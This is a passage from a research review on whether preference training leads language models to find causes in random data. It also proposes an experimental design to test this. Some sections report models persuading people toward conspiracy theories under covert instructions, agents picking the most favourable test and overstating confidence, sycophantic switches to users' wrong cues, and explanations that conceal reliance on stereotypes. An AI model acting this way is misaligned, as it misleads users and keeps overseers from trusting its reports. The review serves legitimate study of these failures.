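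Ghafouri and colleagues checked how consistent raters were in two datasets. When they removed the least consistent raters from data on harmful content, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Random errors tend to cancel out in an average, so a shift that large suggests that the inconsistent raters leaned in a particular direction. However, judging harm is very different from judging explanations. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that raters often have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

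The two kinds of error would affect the fund example differently. If a share q of choices are coin flips and the other raters choose the story with probability p, the observed share is

observed share = (1 − q)p + q/2

If 30% of choices were random and raters chose the story 55% of the time overall, the remaining choices would favor it about 57% of the time, so random choices make a preference look weaker than it is. But if undecided raters choose whichever answer is longer or more vivid, and that is usually the story, they could produce the 55% result without preferring causes to chance. The reward model would learn from their choices either way.

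Asking raters the same question twice, with the order of the answers reversed, would expose some of these unstable choices, but not a rater's consistent preference for the longer answer.

### A chatbot that argued for conspiracy theories

The study that comes closest to comparing false coherence with a more accurate alternative used conversations rather than pairs of answers. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,724 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as a plot behind the assassination of John F. Kennedy, and rated how likely it was to be true. The researchers kept only people whose ratings were between 25 and 75 out of 100. Participants were then randomly assigned to discuss the theory with a version of GPT-4o secretly instructed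 to argue for it or one secretly instructed to argue against it.

In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of the model without its usual safeguards. Belief rose by 13.7 points on average among people whose chatbot argued for the theory, and fell by 12.1 points among those whose chatbot argued against it. People also rated the chatbot that argued for the theory more favourably:

| Average rating | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
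|---|---|---|
| Quality of its arguments (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| How much new information it gave (1 to 10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |
| How collaborative it was (−2 to 2) | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Increase in trust in AI (7-point scale) | 0.51 | 0.37 |

The gap in argument quality is about a third of a standard deviation. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random person from the first group would give a higher rating than a random person from the second about 59% of the time, slightly above the hypothetical 55% for the fund. Training can strongly amplify a lead of that size, as the earlier arithmetic shows. But nobody in this study chose between two answers, so the 59% is only a rough guide to the size of the gap.

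People gave the arguments for the theory higher ratings even though they were less accurate. The researchers used another AI system to check the chatbots' factual claims. Claims made for the theory averaged 70 out of 100 for accuracy, and claims made against it averaged 79. Participants thought the two chatbots were about equally unbiased. A second experiment with the standard GPT-4o gave similar results, so the usual safeguards made little difference.

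The ratings don't show that people prefer conspiracy theories because the theories connect events. Participants had chosen theories they partly believed, so the chatbot arguing against the theory had to contradict them, while the one arguing for it could build on what they already thought. Costello and colleagues suggest this as a reason the chatbot arguing against the theory seemed less collaborative. The one arguing for it also told people more things they hadn't heard before, which may have made its arguments seem better.

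Marsh and Kleinberg's participants read about mostly unfamiliar topics, with no conversation, and thought conspiracy theories explained less than fact-based accounts did. That fits the idea that the higher ratings came more from agreement and interaction than from the theories themselves.

Neither chatbot had instructions to say that an event happened by chance. Someone who argues that there was no plot to kill Kennedy will usually say that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone, which is also a causal explanation. The study therefore compares a less accurate causal explanation with a more accurate one, and an answer that attributes the event to chance might do better or worse than the more accurate explanation.

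In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told both chatbots to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Accuracy scores rose to about 90 in both groups. The chatbot arguing for a theory raised belief by 4.8 points, compared with 11.9 for the standard model in the second experiment, while the one arguing against it was about as persuasive as before. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the chatbot didn't properly argue for the theory. Often it began by supporting the theory but ended up arguing against it as it brought in accurate facts.

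The instruction didn't remove the problem, because true facts can still support a false story. Even among the conversations with the most accurate claims, those in which the chatbot argued for a theory raised belief in it by 8 to 13 points, depending on the experiment. The chatbot could select suggestive facts, leave out their context or place them side by side so they seemed connected. A story about a lucky fund manager can mislead in the same way.

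### Length, detail, agreement and effort

If raters do choose the story about the fund more often, they may like something about it other than the cause. The story might be longer or more detailed, agree with what the question implies, or look as if more work went into it. The story's lead of 0.20 could be the sum of several such differences. With invented figures, it might look like this:

| Difference between the answers | Contribution to the story's lead |
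|---|---|
| The story is longer | 0.05 |
| It contains more detail | 0.08 |
| It agrees with the question | 0.07 |
| It seems to have taken more effort | 0.05 |
| It names a cause | −0.05 |
| Total | 0.20 |

Here raters slightly prefer chance as an explanation but still choose the story 55% of the time. If the chance answer were as long, detailed and careful as the story, and the user asked a neutral question, raters would choose it about 51% of the time. A model that started out evenly split would then give the chance answer about 62% of the time after training with β = 0.1.

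Length no longer reliably raises an answer's score. Fein and colleagues compared correct answers of about 170 words with padded versions of about 480 words. The old reward model was no better than chance at picking the short correct answers over wrong ones, but did much better with the padded versions. Several newer models did worse with the padded versions, probably because their developers had overcorrected for a preference for length. A long story about the fund could therefore gain points from one reward model and lose them with another.

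A preference for detail is more likely to favour a causal story than an answer that credits chance. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised concrete steps and activities over abstract advice about mindset gained 17 points. *RewardExplainer* (2026), which tries to describe in words what reward models favour, found that these models gave higher scores to step-by-step explanations. A manager's method is easy to present that way: find neglected companies, avoid debt, wait for prices to recover. But *RewardExplainer* also found a preference for plain, upfront answers with little digression, which could help an answer that begins "Mostly luck" and then gives the numbers.

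Even recent reward models can favour wrong answers that agree with the user. Fein and colleagues added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that each model could answer correctly. The newer models then favoured the wrong answer 24% to 58% of the time, and the old one 63% of the time. The method that had worked for hedges failed here, because making the models agree less with wrong suggestions also made them agree less with correct ones. A question like "Why has this fund beaten the market?" only implies that there is a reason, so it probably has a weaker effect than a wrong answer stated outright.

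Effort is the hardest of these to assess, since raters see only the finished answer. A story full of specifics can look well researched even if the chatbot invented the connections, while "it was luck" can look like a way to avoid the question. The penalty for uncertain or deflecting answers in HH-RLHF could reflect a preference for apparent effort, but a dislike of uncertainty would explain it equally well. An answer that attributes the event to chance would also show effort if it included the calculation behind it.

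Why raters prefer causal stories determines what training teaches. If they reward detail or effort, a chatbot can earn a higher score by explaining luck more thoroughly. If they reward agreement with the user, it will tend to tell causal stories when users ask "why" and be more even-handed when they ask "Was it skill or luck?". Only raters who prefer causal explanations for their own sake would favour the story when the question is neutral and the chance answer is just as detailed, careful and confident.

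## Whether trained models find causes in random data, and why

A preference for causal stories among raters or reward models matters only if it changes what chatbots write. In several studies since 2025, most models given data with no pattern or cause in it reported one anyway, at least some of the time. That alone doesn't show that preference training taught them to, because models also learn from ordinary text and example answers, and the questions in these studies often suggested there was something to find.

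### Asked to explain a rule that isn't there

Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025), in *The Idola Tribus of AI*, showed five models five numbers from each of 724 series and asked for the rule behind each series. Some series, such as 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, followed a simple rule. In 100 others, such as 54, 1, 78, 7, 49, the numbers were random, between 1 and 99. The title comes from Francis Bacon, who wrote in 1620 that people suppose more order in the world than they find.

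All five models got every arithmetic series right. On the random series, they succeeded only 26.8% of the time on average, either by calling the series random (12.8% of the time) or by describing a pattern that fitted the numbers. Most of the other answers gave rules that did not fit the numbers. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini gave explanations involving atomic numbers, football players, tarot cards and telephone country codes.

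The prompt began "Please explain the regularity in the following number series", which assumes there is one. A model can call the series random only by rejecting that assumption, just as a chatbot asked "Why has this fund beaten the market?" has to reject part of the question to answer that it was luck. Looking for a rule is sensible, because people who ask about a number series usually have one in mind, but a model still shouldn't offer a rule that the five numbers plainly break.

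The researchers then added a sentence allowing the models to answer that a series was random if they found no significant regularity. The table gives the success rates on the random series.

| Model | Original prompt | Prompt that allows "random" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8% | 83% |
| o3 | 52% | 94% |
| o4-mini | 43% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0% | 86% |
| Average | 26.8% | 78.0% |

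Four of the five models could evidently recognise a random series but seldom said so without permission. With permission, they still explained all the arithmetic series and nearly all the geometric ones, but it also led to some overconfident answers of "random". Some series followed a simple rule except for one number that was off by one, and o4-mini called 59% of one such group random. Ishikawa and colleagues counted that answer as a success, although the best answer would have been the rule and its exception.

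The scoring on random series was also generous. The numbers 54, 1, 78, 7, 49 go down, up, down and up, so "the series alternates between falls and rises" accurately describes them. But 32 of the 120 possible orders of five different numbers alternate, and a reader who trusted the pattern would wrongly expect the next number to be lower.

The judge was o3, which rejected 48 of its own 100 answers about random series. Ishikawa and colleagues conclude that o3 gave explanations it could itself identify as wrong. The rejections are weaker evidence for this than they look, because o3 was told how each series had been generated when it was judging but not when it was answering.

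### Suspicious emails and rising prices

Number series don't involve motives or events, so tests that use them reveal little about how models explain a promotion or a profit. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), Mai, Shao and colleagues tested nine models on short stories that Whitson and Galinsky had used with people. In one, your boss and a coworker suddenly exchange more emails the day before you learn that you won't get a promotion. In the other, you own shares in one of three local construction companies whose owners' families stay at the same bed and breakfast. All three companies later raise their prices, and your shares do well.

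The researchers collected 100 answers from each model and recruited 100 people. The models and people rated how likely the events were to be connected, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (a great deal), with 4 meaning "uncertain". The models averaged 5.37 and the people 4.34. Averages for individual models ranged from 4.14 to 6.46.

An average rating above 4 may be correct, although Mai and colleagues treat it as evidence of an illusory pattern. Three competitors planning to fix prices would have to meet, and would then raise their prices together. The events in the story are more likely if there was a plot, and price-fixing is common enough to take seriously. Since the stories are invented, no one can say what the right rating is. The study shows that models rated the connections as stronger than people did, but it doesn't show that the models were wrong more often.

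The researchers also tested four of the models on altered stories. In one version, the evidence counted against a connection (for example, the promotion decision came before the emails). In another, the evidence directly supported one (for example, records showed that the coworker had influenced the decision).

| Model | Evidence against | Original story | Direct evidence for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.60 | 5.89 | 6.71 |
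| GPT-5.2 | 2.55 | 6.24 | 6.98 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.62 | 5.94 | 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.67 | 4.58 | 6.70 |

So the models didn't give every story a high number, but three of the four rated the original stories much closer to the version with direct evidence than to the version with evidence against a connection. Eight further stories gave similar results. In one, a rival restaurant's manager talks to a health inspector shortly before your restaurant fails an inspection. No people rated the altered or additional stories, so it's unclear whether people would have reacted differently from the models. All ten stories point to a suspect, which makes them a poor guide to events like a lottery win or a lucky run of returns.

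Mai and colleagues excluded answers that gave no clear choice or rating. This could have removed some of the most honest answers, but it made little difference, because they dropped at most 10 of any model's 100 answers to a task and only 14 of the 900 answers to the two stories. A more serious problem is that the instructions told the models they must answer, and each question named a possible connection. Someone who thought the stories gave no basis for judging could only choose 4.

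When the researchers asked the models to think step by step, the average rating fell from 24% to 11% above the human average. A longer reminder to consider other explanations and acknowledge uncertainty lowered Llama's average from 5.94 to 4.90 and Gemma's from 5.12 to 3.80.

They then tried to get the same effect without the reminder by steering the models, which means changing their internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder to break down the activity of three open models into features, and picked the ten that differed most with and without the reminder. While a model wrote its answer, they shifted its activity along those ten features in the direction the reminder had moved them. Llama's average fell to 4.48, Gemma's to 4.04 and a DeepSeek model's from 4.14 to 3.80. Answer quality dropped by about 5%.

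Their controls on Llama make the result harder to interpret. Steering with ten randomly chosen features lowered its average to 5.31, a drop more than 40% as large as the full effect. If the selected features controlled the tendency, steering them in the opposite direction should have strengthened it, but the average stayed at 5.98 and 37 answers were unusable. Steering can evidently make a model more cautious about connections, but it doesn't show which stage of training made the model less cautious.

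### When choosing the larger group makes sense

In Mai and colleagues' other two tasks, people and models chose between two groups. In one, they read about two communities of animals and chose which should supply a teammate. The larger community had done 18 good things and 8 bad ones, and the smaller had done 9 good and 4 bad. People chose the smaller community 46% of the time, and models chose it 15% of the time. In the other, similar task, about two companies, people chose the company with fewer reports 40% of the time, and models chose it 31% of the time.

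The proportion of good behaviour is the same in both communities, so Mai and colleagues assume that an unbiased chooser would pick each half the time. But a small sample is weaker evidence about how a community usually behaves. If every rate of good behaviour from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand, the best estimate after seeing the evidence is

expected rate = (good acts + 1) / (all acts + 2)

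This gives 19/28, or 67.9%, for the larger community and 10/15, or 66.7%, for the smaller. The formula pulls both estimates towards 50%, and it pulls the smaller community's estimate further because there is less evidence about it. Anyone reasoning this way should choose the larger community every time. Someone who expected animals to behave well 80% of the time should choose the smaller one, because its estimate would rise more.

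In one control, the larger community had a slightly worse record, with 16 good acts and 8 bad, against 9 good and 4 bad for the smaller one. The smaller community now scores higher under the formula, by 66.7% to 65.4%, but the four models tested chose it only 22% to 35% of the time. This partly answers the objection, but the margin is tiny and depends on the prior. The formula's prior is equivalent to having already seen one good and one bad act from each community. With three of each, the larger community would be narrowly ahead again, by 63.3% to 63.2%.

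The models' written reasons are more revealing than these margins. Mai and colleagues found that the models often wrote that more positive statements meant a better community. This is a mistake because the larger community also had more negative statements.

The percentages may also exaggerate the difference between models and people. A hundred people hold a range of opinions, but a hundred answers from one model all reflect the same preferences. A model that slightly prefers the larger community may choose it nearly every time. The gap between 15% and 46% could therefore partly reflect how consistently the models act on a small preference.

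### Useless drugs and data with no signal

The contingency experiment avoids some of these problems because the patients in its invented medical records recovered equally often with and without the drug. In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave three models 1,000 sets of these records, each listing 20 to 100 patients.

| Model | Average rating of the treatment | Share of ratings that were 0 |
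|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% |

Knowledge of real medicines can't explain these ratings, because the models rated treatments with invented names at least as highly as established drugs. But the scale ran in only one direction, which exaggerates the illusion in people and may do so in models. The instructions were also confusing, since they asked for a number from 1 to 100 but defined 0 as "non-effective". Carro and colleagues included no treatments that worked and no human comparison, so it's unclear whether the models would have rated a useful drug higher, or whether people would have done better on the same lists.

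All three models are now old, and they answered without working through the numbers. Newer agents can write and run code, so they can easily compare two recovery rates, but they can still misread the results. *Fisher-R1* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for statistical testing, reports that current agents make subtle errors even when the correct test is well defined.

In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) gave the coding agent GPT-5.2-Codex a yes-or-no question about each of 11 real datasets. They also gave it versions in which they had shuffled every column separately, destroying any relationship between the variables. The agent sometimes answered with a strong yes even on the shuffled data. In some cases it had misunderstood statistical significance, and in others it had tried several tests and based its answer on the one with the lowest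 p-value. The agent also estimated how its conclusion would compare with those of repeat analyses. On shuffled data, these estimates correlated only weakly (0.18) with the actual results.

Human researchers also disagree about what a dataset shows. One of the datasets came from a project in which 29 teams of researchers examined whether footballers with darker skin get more red cards. Rewolinski and colleagues found that 76% of the teams' reports and 86% of the agent's analyses supported the claim that they do. That comparison used the real data, where the right answer is unknown, so it doesn't show whether people would have made fewer mistakes than the agent on the shuffled versions.

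The test closest to the fund example is also the newest. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave four agents simulated datasets, each with 700 months of investment returns and eight variables that might predict them. Each agent had to decide whether it could forecast returns better than their historical average. In 110 of the datasets, none of the variables was related to returns. The agents still reported that they could beat the average in 16% to 44% of these, compared with 8% for a standard statistical test.

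An unrelated variable will sometimes appear to predict returns by luck, and testing eight variables gives eight chances for this to happen. In a large set of simulations with no real predictor, the best of the eight passed an ordinary 5% significance test 39% of the time. The standard test corrects for the number of variables tried. An agent that tries several and reports the best without this correction is selecting by result, as the user does when asking about a fund only after it has won five years in a row.

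Liu then told three of the agents to report success only if the result was significant at the 5% level after accounting for everything they had tried. The table shows how often these agents reported success when there was nothing to find and when one variable explained 1% of the variation in returns.

| | No predictor, without the rule | No predictor, with the rule | Weak predictor, without the rule | Weak predictor, with the rule |
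|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

When told to apply a strict standard, the agents could do so, but they then missed many real predictors. GPT-6.1 Sol's false alarm rate fell from one in five to zero, but it went from finding most of the weak predictors to finding almost none. The original instructions set no standard of evidence, so the false alarms partly reflect how much evidence each agent thought was enough. But the agents were also overconfident. When the three commercial agents said they could beat the average, they put the probability at 59% to 69%, but their forecasts beat it only 35% to 48% of the time.

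### How much is due to the question?

Prompts had large effects in these studies. Ishikawa and colleagues found that the same models called random number series random 12.8% of the time with one prompt and 75.8% with another. Most of the failures on random series therefore came from how the models responded to the wording, not from an inability to recognise randomness.

Liu found a similar effect with the three commercial agents. In some versions of the task, Liu included a sentence telling the agents that earlier research had found a genuine signal, and in others, one telling them that forecasting was very unlikely to work. On identical data, Claude Opus 5.5 reported success 61% of the time after the optimistic sentence and 32% after the sceptical one. For GPT-6.1 Terra, the figures were 87% and 34%. Some of this shift is reasonable, because earlier research should affect the prior odds,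 but the study can't separate sensible updating from a tendency to go along with the prompt's suggestion.

The prompt isn't an entirely separate explanation from training, though, because training shapes how a model responds to a prompt. One model might reject a false premise that another accepts.

Mai and colleagues' study can't separate the effects of different training stages, because developers had already tuned all nine models to follow instructions. Two of the models are closely related, and each has about 8 billion parameters. Meta's own Llama model gave the stories an average of 5.94, while DeepSeek's version, trained to imitate a larger reasoning model's answers, gave them 4.14. Tuning may therefore matter a great deal, but the two models also differ in other ways, including how much they reason before answering.

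### Stories learned from ordinary text

Models may already have the habit of finding causes in random data from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn to continue ordinary text. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) describes how models absorb causal relations from this text as associations between words. A base model, which has had only this training, could therefore tell a causal story about a lucky fund.

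Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested where such biases come from by training each of two base models separately on two sets of example answers. They measured 32 biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number or by the way a choice is worded. Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models trained on the same example answers.

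That result is about the overall pattern, and tuning can still greatly change the strength of a particular bias. One measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, runs from −1 to 1. Tuning raised one model's score from −0.03 to 0.50 and lowered the other's from 0.04 to −0.32. Itzhak and colleagues varied only the example answers, so their experiment provides little evidence about preference training.

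### Agreement with the user

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger role for tuning. The researchers gave multiple-choice questions to base and tuned versions of five models. They then added misleading cues, such as a user's remark that the answer was C, and counted how often a model switched from the right answer to the suggested one.

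| Model | Switches, base version | Switches, tuned version (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | 7,150 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5,580 | 3,680 |

These are counts, so a base model that answered fewer questions correctly also had fewer chances to switch, but that could hardly explain gaps this large. Qwen is an exception, perhaps because its pretraining text included material that tuned models had written or selected. In the other four families, the tendency to follow misleading cues came mostly from tuning.

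"Explain the regularity" is a similar cue, so tuned models may be more likely than base models to accept that there is a regularity. This is only an inference, because Ishikawa and colleagues tested no base models. It also doesn't isolate the effect of preference training, because Gupta and colleagues compared base models with finished ones, which had usually learned from example answers too. Examples that always answer the question as asked could teach a model to accept a question's premise even without raters.

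### What preference training adds

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) also warns that training on human judgments can amplify the biases in them.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, came close to isolating the effect of preference training. They compared the base version of a Llama 3.1 model with a version trained on example answers and others that also had preference training. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the tuned versions strongly favoured 7, also a common human choice, and Meta's version gave it most of the time. Of the tuned versions, the one trained only on example answers came closest to an even spread.

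The base model also chose 7 most often, but only by a small margin. Tuning seems to have turned this slight preference into a strong one, much as the Bradley-Terry arithmetic predicts for a slight preference among raters. This supports the suspicion that Mai and colleagues' percentages overstate the difference between models and people.

When asked for ten random numbers from 0 to 10, the tuned versions also avoided repeats, as the students in Barcelona did with coin tosses. A truly random list of this kind most often contains three repeats. The base model's lists also most often contained three, but every tuned version's lists most often contained none. Among the larger models, the version trained on example answers was again closer to random than the versions given preference training.

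However, producing random numbers is different from interpreting them. A model that always picks 7 might still recognise a random series, and one that avoids repeats when generating numbers might not find repeats suspicious in data it is given. West and Potts didn't ask their models to explain anything. Their results suggest that preference training makes answers more predictable, but not that it makes models attribute chance events to causes.

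In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) asked a model to fill in "his" or "her" in sentences about people in various jobs and to explain its choice. They told it not to rely on stereotypes about the jobs. To check whether it used stereotypes anyway, the researchers compared its answers with those it gave when they replaced the job with a neutral word such as "person".

They then had a reward model choose the best of up to 16 answers. Choosing from 16 answers instead of taking a single one raised the share of stereotyped answers from 56.7% to 72.4%. The job's effect on the answers grew from 7.6 to 20.9 percentage points, but the share of explanations in which the chatbot said it had used the job rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%. The reward model had access to the explanation but not to how the chatbot had actually reached its answer, so an explanation that left out the stereotype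 could still get a high score.

Training the model on the reward model's choices had a similar effect. Across this task and one with mathematics problems, the model relied more on the forbidden information in seven of eight comparisons, while its admissions of doing so rose more slowly or fell. This is the most direct evidence here about preference training, because Ferreira and colleagues compared the same model before and after it. The starting model already had some tuning, so the experiment measures the effect of additional preference training.

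Ferreira and colleagues studied a model's explanations of its own answers, while the worry about the fund concerns explanations of events in the world. In both cases, training can reward an explanation for how it reads, because a reward model can't observe the chatbot's reasoning or whether patience caused the five good years. But Ferreira and colleagues' reward models gave higher scores to answers that appeared to obey the instructions, which is different from favouring causes over chance.

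The wording of the question has the strongest direct support of the four possible explanations, because changing a single sentence greatly changed the results. Models probably learn many of the stories in pretraining, and tuning makes most models much more likely to follow a cue. The evidence that preference training has a separate effect is weaker, because neither study that isolates it asked about chance events. Most of the model versions that West and Potts compared came from Tulu, a set of openly published training recipes with a separate model for each stage. Testing those models on Ishikawa and colleagues' random series, or asking them about a lucky fund, would show whether causal answers become more common after training on examples or after training on preferences.

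## How to test for the tendency

A good test would compare causal narratives with answers that cite chance, both for events that have a cause and for events that don't. If researchers only gave models random data and counted how often they named a cause, a model that attributed everything to luck would get a perfect score, and the count wouldn't show which answers raters prefer. Nobody appears to have run the fuller experiment, so the design below is a proposal that borrows methods from research on related questions.

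### Two answers and two versions of the facts

Suppose an online shop shows its old checkout page to 1,000 visitors and a new page with a shorter form to another 1,000, and more people buy from the new page. Researchers can simulate these sales figures in two ways. In one version, every visitor has a 10% chance of buying, whichever page they see. This is a null item, a test question where researchers know the difference is due to chance. In the other version, they add a real cause by raising the chance of buying to 13% for visitors who see the new page.

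Raters would choose between the same two answers each time:

- "The new page sold more because its form is shorter. With fewer boxes to fill in, fewer visitors gave up before paying."
- "The new page sold more because of luck. With this many visitors, two equally good pages will often differ by this much."

The answer that names a cause is right when the sales figures contain a planted cause and wrong when they vary only by chance, and the reverse is true of the answer that credits chance. Because the wording of the answers stays the same, a change in preference between the two versions must come from the sales figures. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) used the same idea in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* to test whether models know when to act. A humidifier helps a very dry room and harms a very wet one, so a model can't answer correctly just by knowing what a humidifier does.

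Both answers have 22 words and sound equally confident. They should also match in warmth and detail, which is harder. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a benchmark with separate tests for length, assertiveness, sentiment and concreteness. A story about a form is naturally more concrete than a statement about luck, so the chance answer needs specifics of its own, such as the number of visitors. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite answers to vary traits such as length or jargon. A model could write the matched answers here too, but people should check that it hasn't made the chance answers duller.

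The test should also include a version of each answer that begins "I'm not sure, but". If raters dislike hedging, they should prefer the unhedged version of each answer. If they dislike explanations based on chance, they should prefer the causal story to the chance answer even when both are hedged or both are unhedged.

Finally, the wording of the question should vary. "What happened here?" is neutral, "Was it the new page or luck?" mentions both possibilities, and "What is behind this jump in sales?" implies a cause. The wording could matter a great deal, since adding one sentence changed most models' answers in Ishikawa and colleagues' study.

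### Events with a known cause, or none

A test that used only checkout pages would show only what people like to read about checkout pages. The table lists other sources of null items, each with a version that contains a real cause.

| Source | Null item | Version with a planted cause |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated sports records | A player has a 50% chance with every shot | The chance rises to 65% after three hits in a row |
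| Two product versions | Both groups get the same product under different labels | One group gets a product that works faster |
| Lottery draws | Every ball is equally likely | One ball comes up twice as often |
| Shuffled data | Researchers shuffle each column of a real table | They add an effect of known size |

Lottery draws are the easiest null items because most people know how a lottery works. Including them would test whether raters prefer a causal story even when chance is obvious.

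Some null items will look as if they have a cause. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) compared 52 pairs of runs, with both runs in each pair from the same AI agent. Three pairs differed significantly at the 5% level, close to the 2.6 expected by chance. Researchers shouldn't discard such items, because users ask about striking results. But someone who names a cause for one may be reasoning well. In the shop example, even an ideal analyst would get about 9% of the items wrong, despite knowing both purchase rates and that half the items had a planted cause for the new page's lead. Researchers should therefore compare a model's score with that analyst's, not with a perfect score.

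A model may also remember what researchers found in real tables. *SleuthBench* (2026) avoids this by planting new effects in public tables, so that the original findings no longer give the answer. Six models with a coding tool correctly answered only 41.9% of its questions about how much each variable contributed. *DSGym* (2026) reports that agents often answer questions about data without reading it. On one benchmark, withholding the files lowered their performance by only 40.5% on average. Asking each question once without the data would show which ones a model can answer by guessing.

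Some existing tests include both items with no effect and items with real effects. Rewolinski and colleagues shuffled data and also simulated outcomes in which real signal explained 0%, 1% or 10% of the variation. Their agent generally became more inclined to answer "yes" as the signal grew. They also tested whether the agent would go along with added statements that the answer was surely yes or surely no. The 8,642 training tasks in *Fisher-R1* include null, borderline and medium effects, and some of the tasks give a hint about the right method. Carro and colleagues used invented records in which the treatment never made a difference, and they recommend adding records in which it helps and others in which it harms.

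These tests score a model's own conclusions, so they could be adapted to compare models before and after preference training. None of them has raters or reward models choose between matched answers.

### How many comparisons raters need to make

To detect that a share p of raters prefer the story, rather than half, the number of comparisons needed is about

n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

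The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% if raters have no preference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real preference.

| True share choosing the story | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | about 4,900 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | about 190 |

With only 400 comparisons, a study would miss a true 55% preference about half the time.

The formula assumes independent comparisons, but one person's choices tend to resemble each other. If each rater judges 20 pairs and the correlation between their choices is 0.05, the number of comparisons needed rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95, from 780 to about 1,500. The comparisons should also cover many events, since 780 comparisons about the checkout page would measure only people's preference between those two answers.

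The 780 comparisons are for null items with plain answers and a neutral question. Raters should make another 780 for items with planted causes. That would be more than enough to detect a rise from 55% to 65% in the share choosing the causal answer, which takes about 380 comparisons of each kind. Detecting a rise from 55% to 60% would take about 1,500 of each.

A second group of raters should say which answer they think is true. If they believe the story on null items, the first group may have chosen it because they misjudged the evidence. If most of them recognise that the result was luck but the first group still picks the story, the first group probably likes it for some other reason.

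### What a reward model's scores depend on

Researchers can have a reward model score thousands of answers cheaply, then estimate how much each feature adds:

r = b₁ × length + b₂ × hedge + b₃ × cause + b₄ × truth + b₅ × (cause × truth)

"Hedge" is 1 for a hedged answer and 0 otherwise, and "cause" is 1 for an answer that names a cause. "Truth" is 1 if the event really has a planted cause. Subtracting the chance answer's score from the story's gives the reward gap:

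gap = b₁ × (difference in length) + b₂ × (difference in hedging) + b₃ + b₅ × truth

The b₄ term cancels because both answers are about the same event. On null items, b₃ is the story's score minus the other answer's, after adjusting for length and hedging, and it should be negative in a good reward model. On items with a planted cause, the difference is b₃ + b₅, which should be positive. If b₅ is close to zero, the reward model isn't using the evidence.

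Suppose b₃ is 0.20, b₅ is 0.90 and b₂ is −0.40 (invented values), and the answers are equally long. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raters with these preferences would choose the plain story over the plain chance answer 55% of the time on null items and 75% of the time when the cause is real. If the chance answer began with a hedge and the story didn't, they would choose the story 65% of the time on null items. A study that compared only the hedged chance answer with the unhedged story would greatly overstate raters' dislike of chance explanations.

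*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) used a similar regression to estimate what reward models would prefer at equal length, and also compared sentences that were equally long. Both precautions are useful, because a regression alone cannot separate a preference for length from a preference for causes if every story is longer than its chance answer by the same amount.

The same terms can predict the log odds of a rater's choice. Comparing the raters' b₃ with the reward model's would show whether the reward model learned the raters' preference accurately, exaggerated it, or acquired one the raters don't have.

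### Before and after preference training

For the last stage, researchers need saved versions of the same model from different points in its training. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists several public model families with one version saved after training on example answers and another after DPO, including OLMo 2, Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and Zephyr. Researchers should give each version the same questions in the same plain format, because the earliest version hasn't been trained to chat.

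In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tracked saved versions of some model families through training on a different task, judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text. On average, models were worse at this after their full training. In most of the families with saved versions, the decline came when the models learned from example answers, and preference training added little. In one case, the decline appeared only with preference training. Comparing only the first and last versions could have made an effect of the example answers look like an effect of preference training.

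Even a change at the preference stage wouldn't necessarily come from human taste. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a reasoning model that was trained to favor a large model's answers over those of a much smaller one. If it gave causes for random events more often afterwards, the reason might be that strong models do this more than weak ones.

A controlled experiment would avoid this problem. Researchers could collect raters' choices on 2,000 matched pairs of responses about null items and mix them into an ordinary preference dataset. They would train one copy of a model on the real choices and another on the same pairs with the winners picked at random. If the first copy produced more causal stories about new null items, the raters' choices would be the cause.

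Laubrock used a similar design, adding about 2,000 judgments with correct, stereotyped or random labels to the same 20,000 conversations. Correct labels for news articles improved the model's judgments of newspaper and textbook passages but made it rank chat messages the wrong way round. The new null items should therefore include kinds of events absent from training.

### Bias and the ability to tell causes from chance

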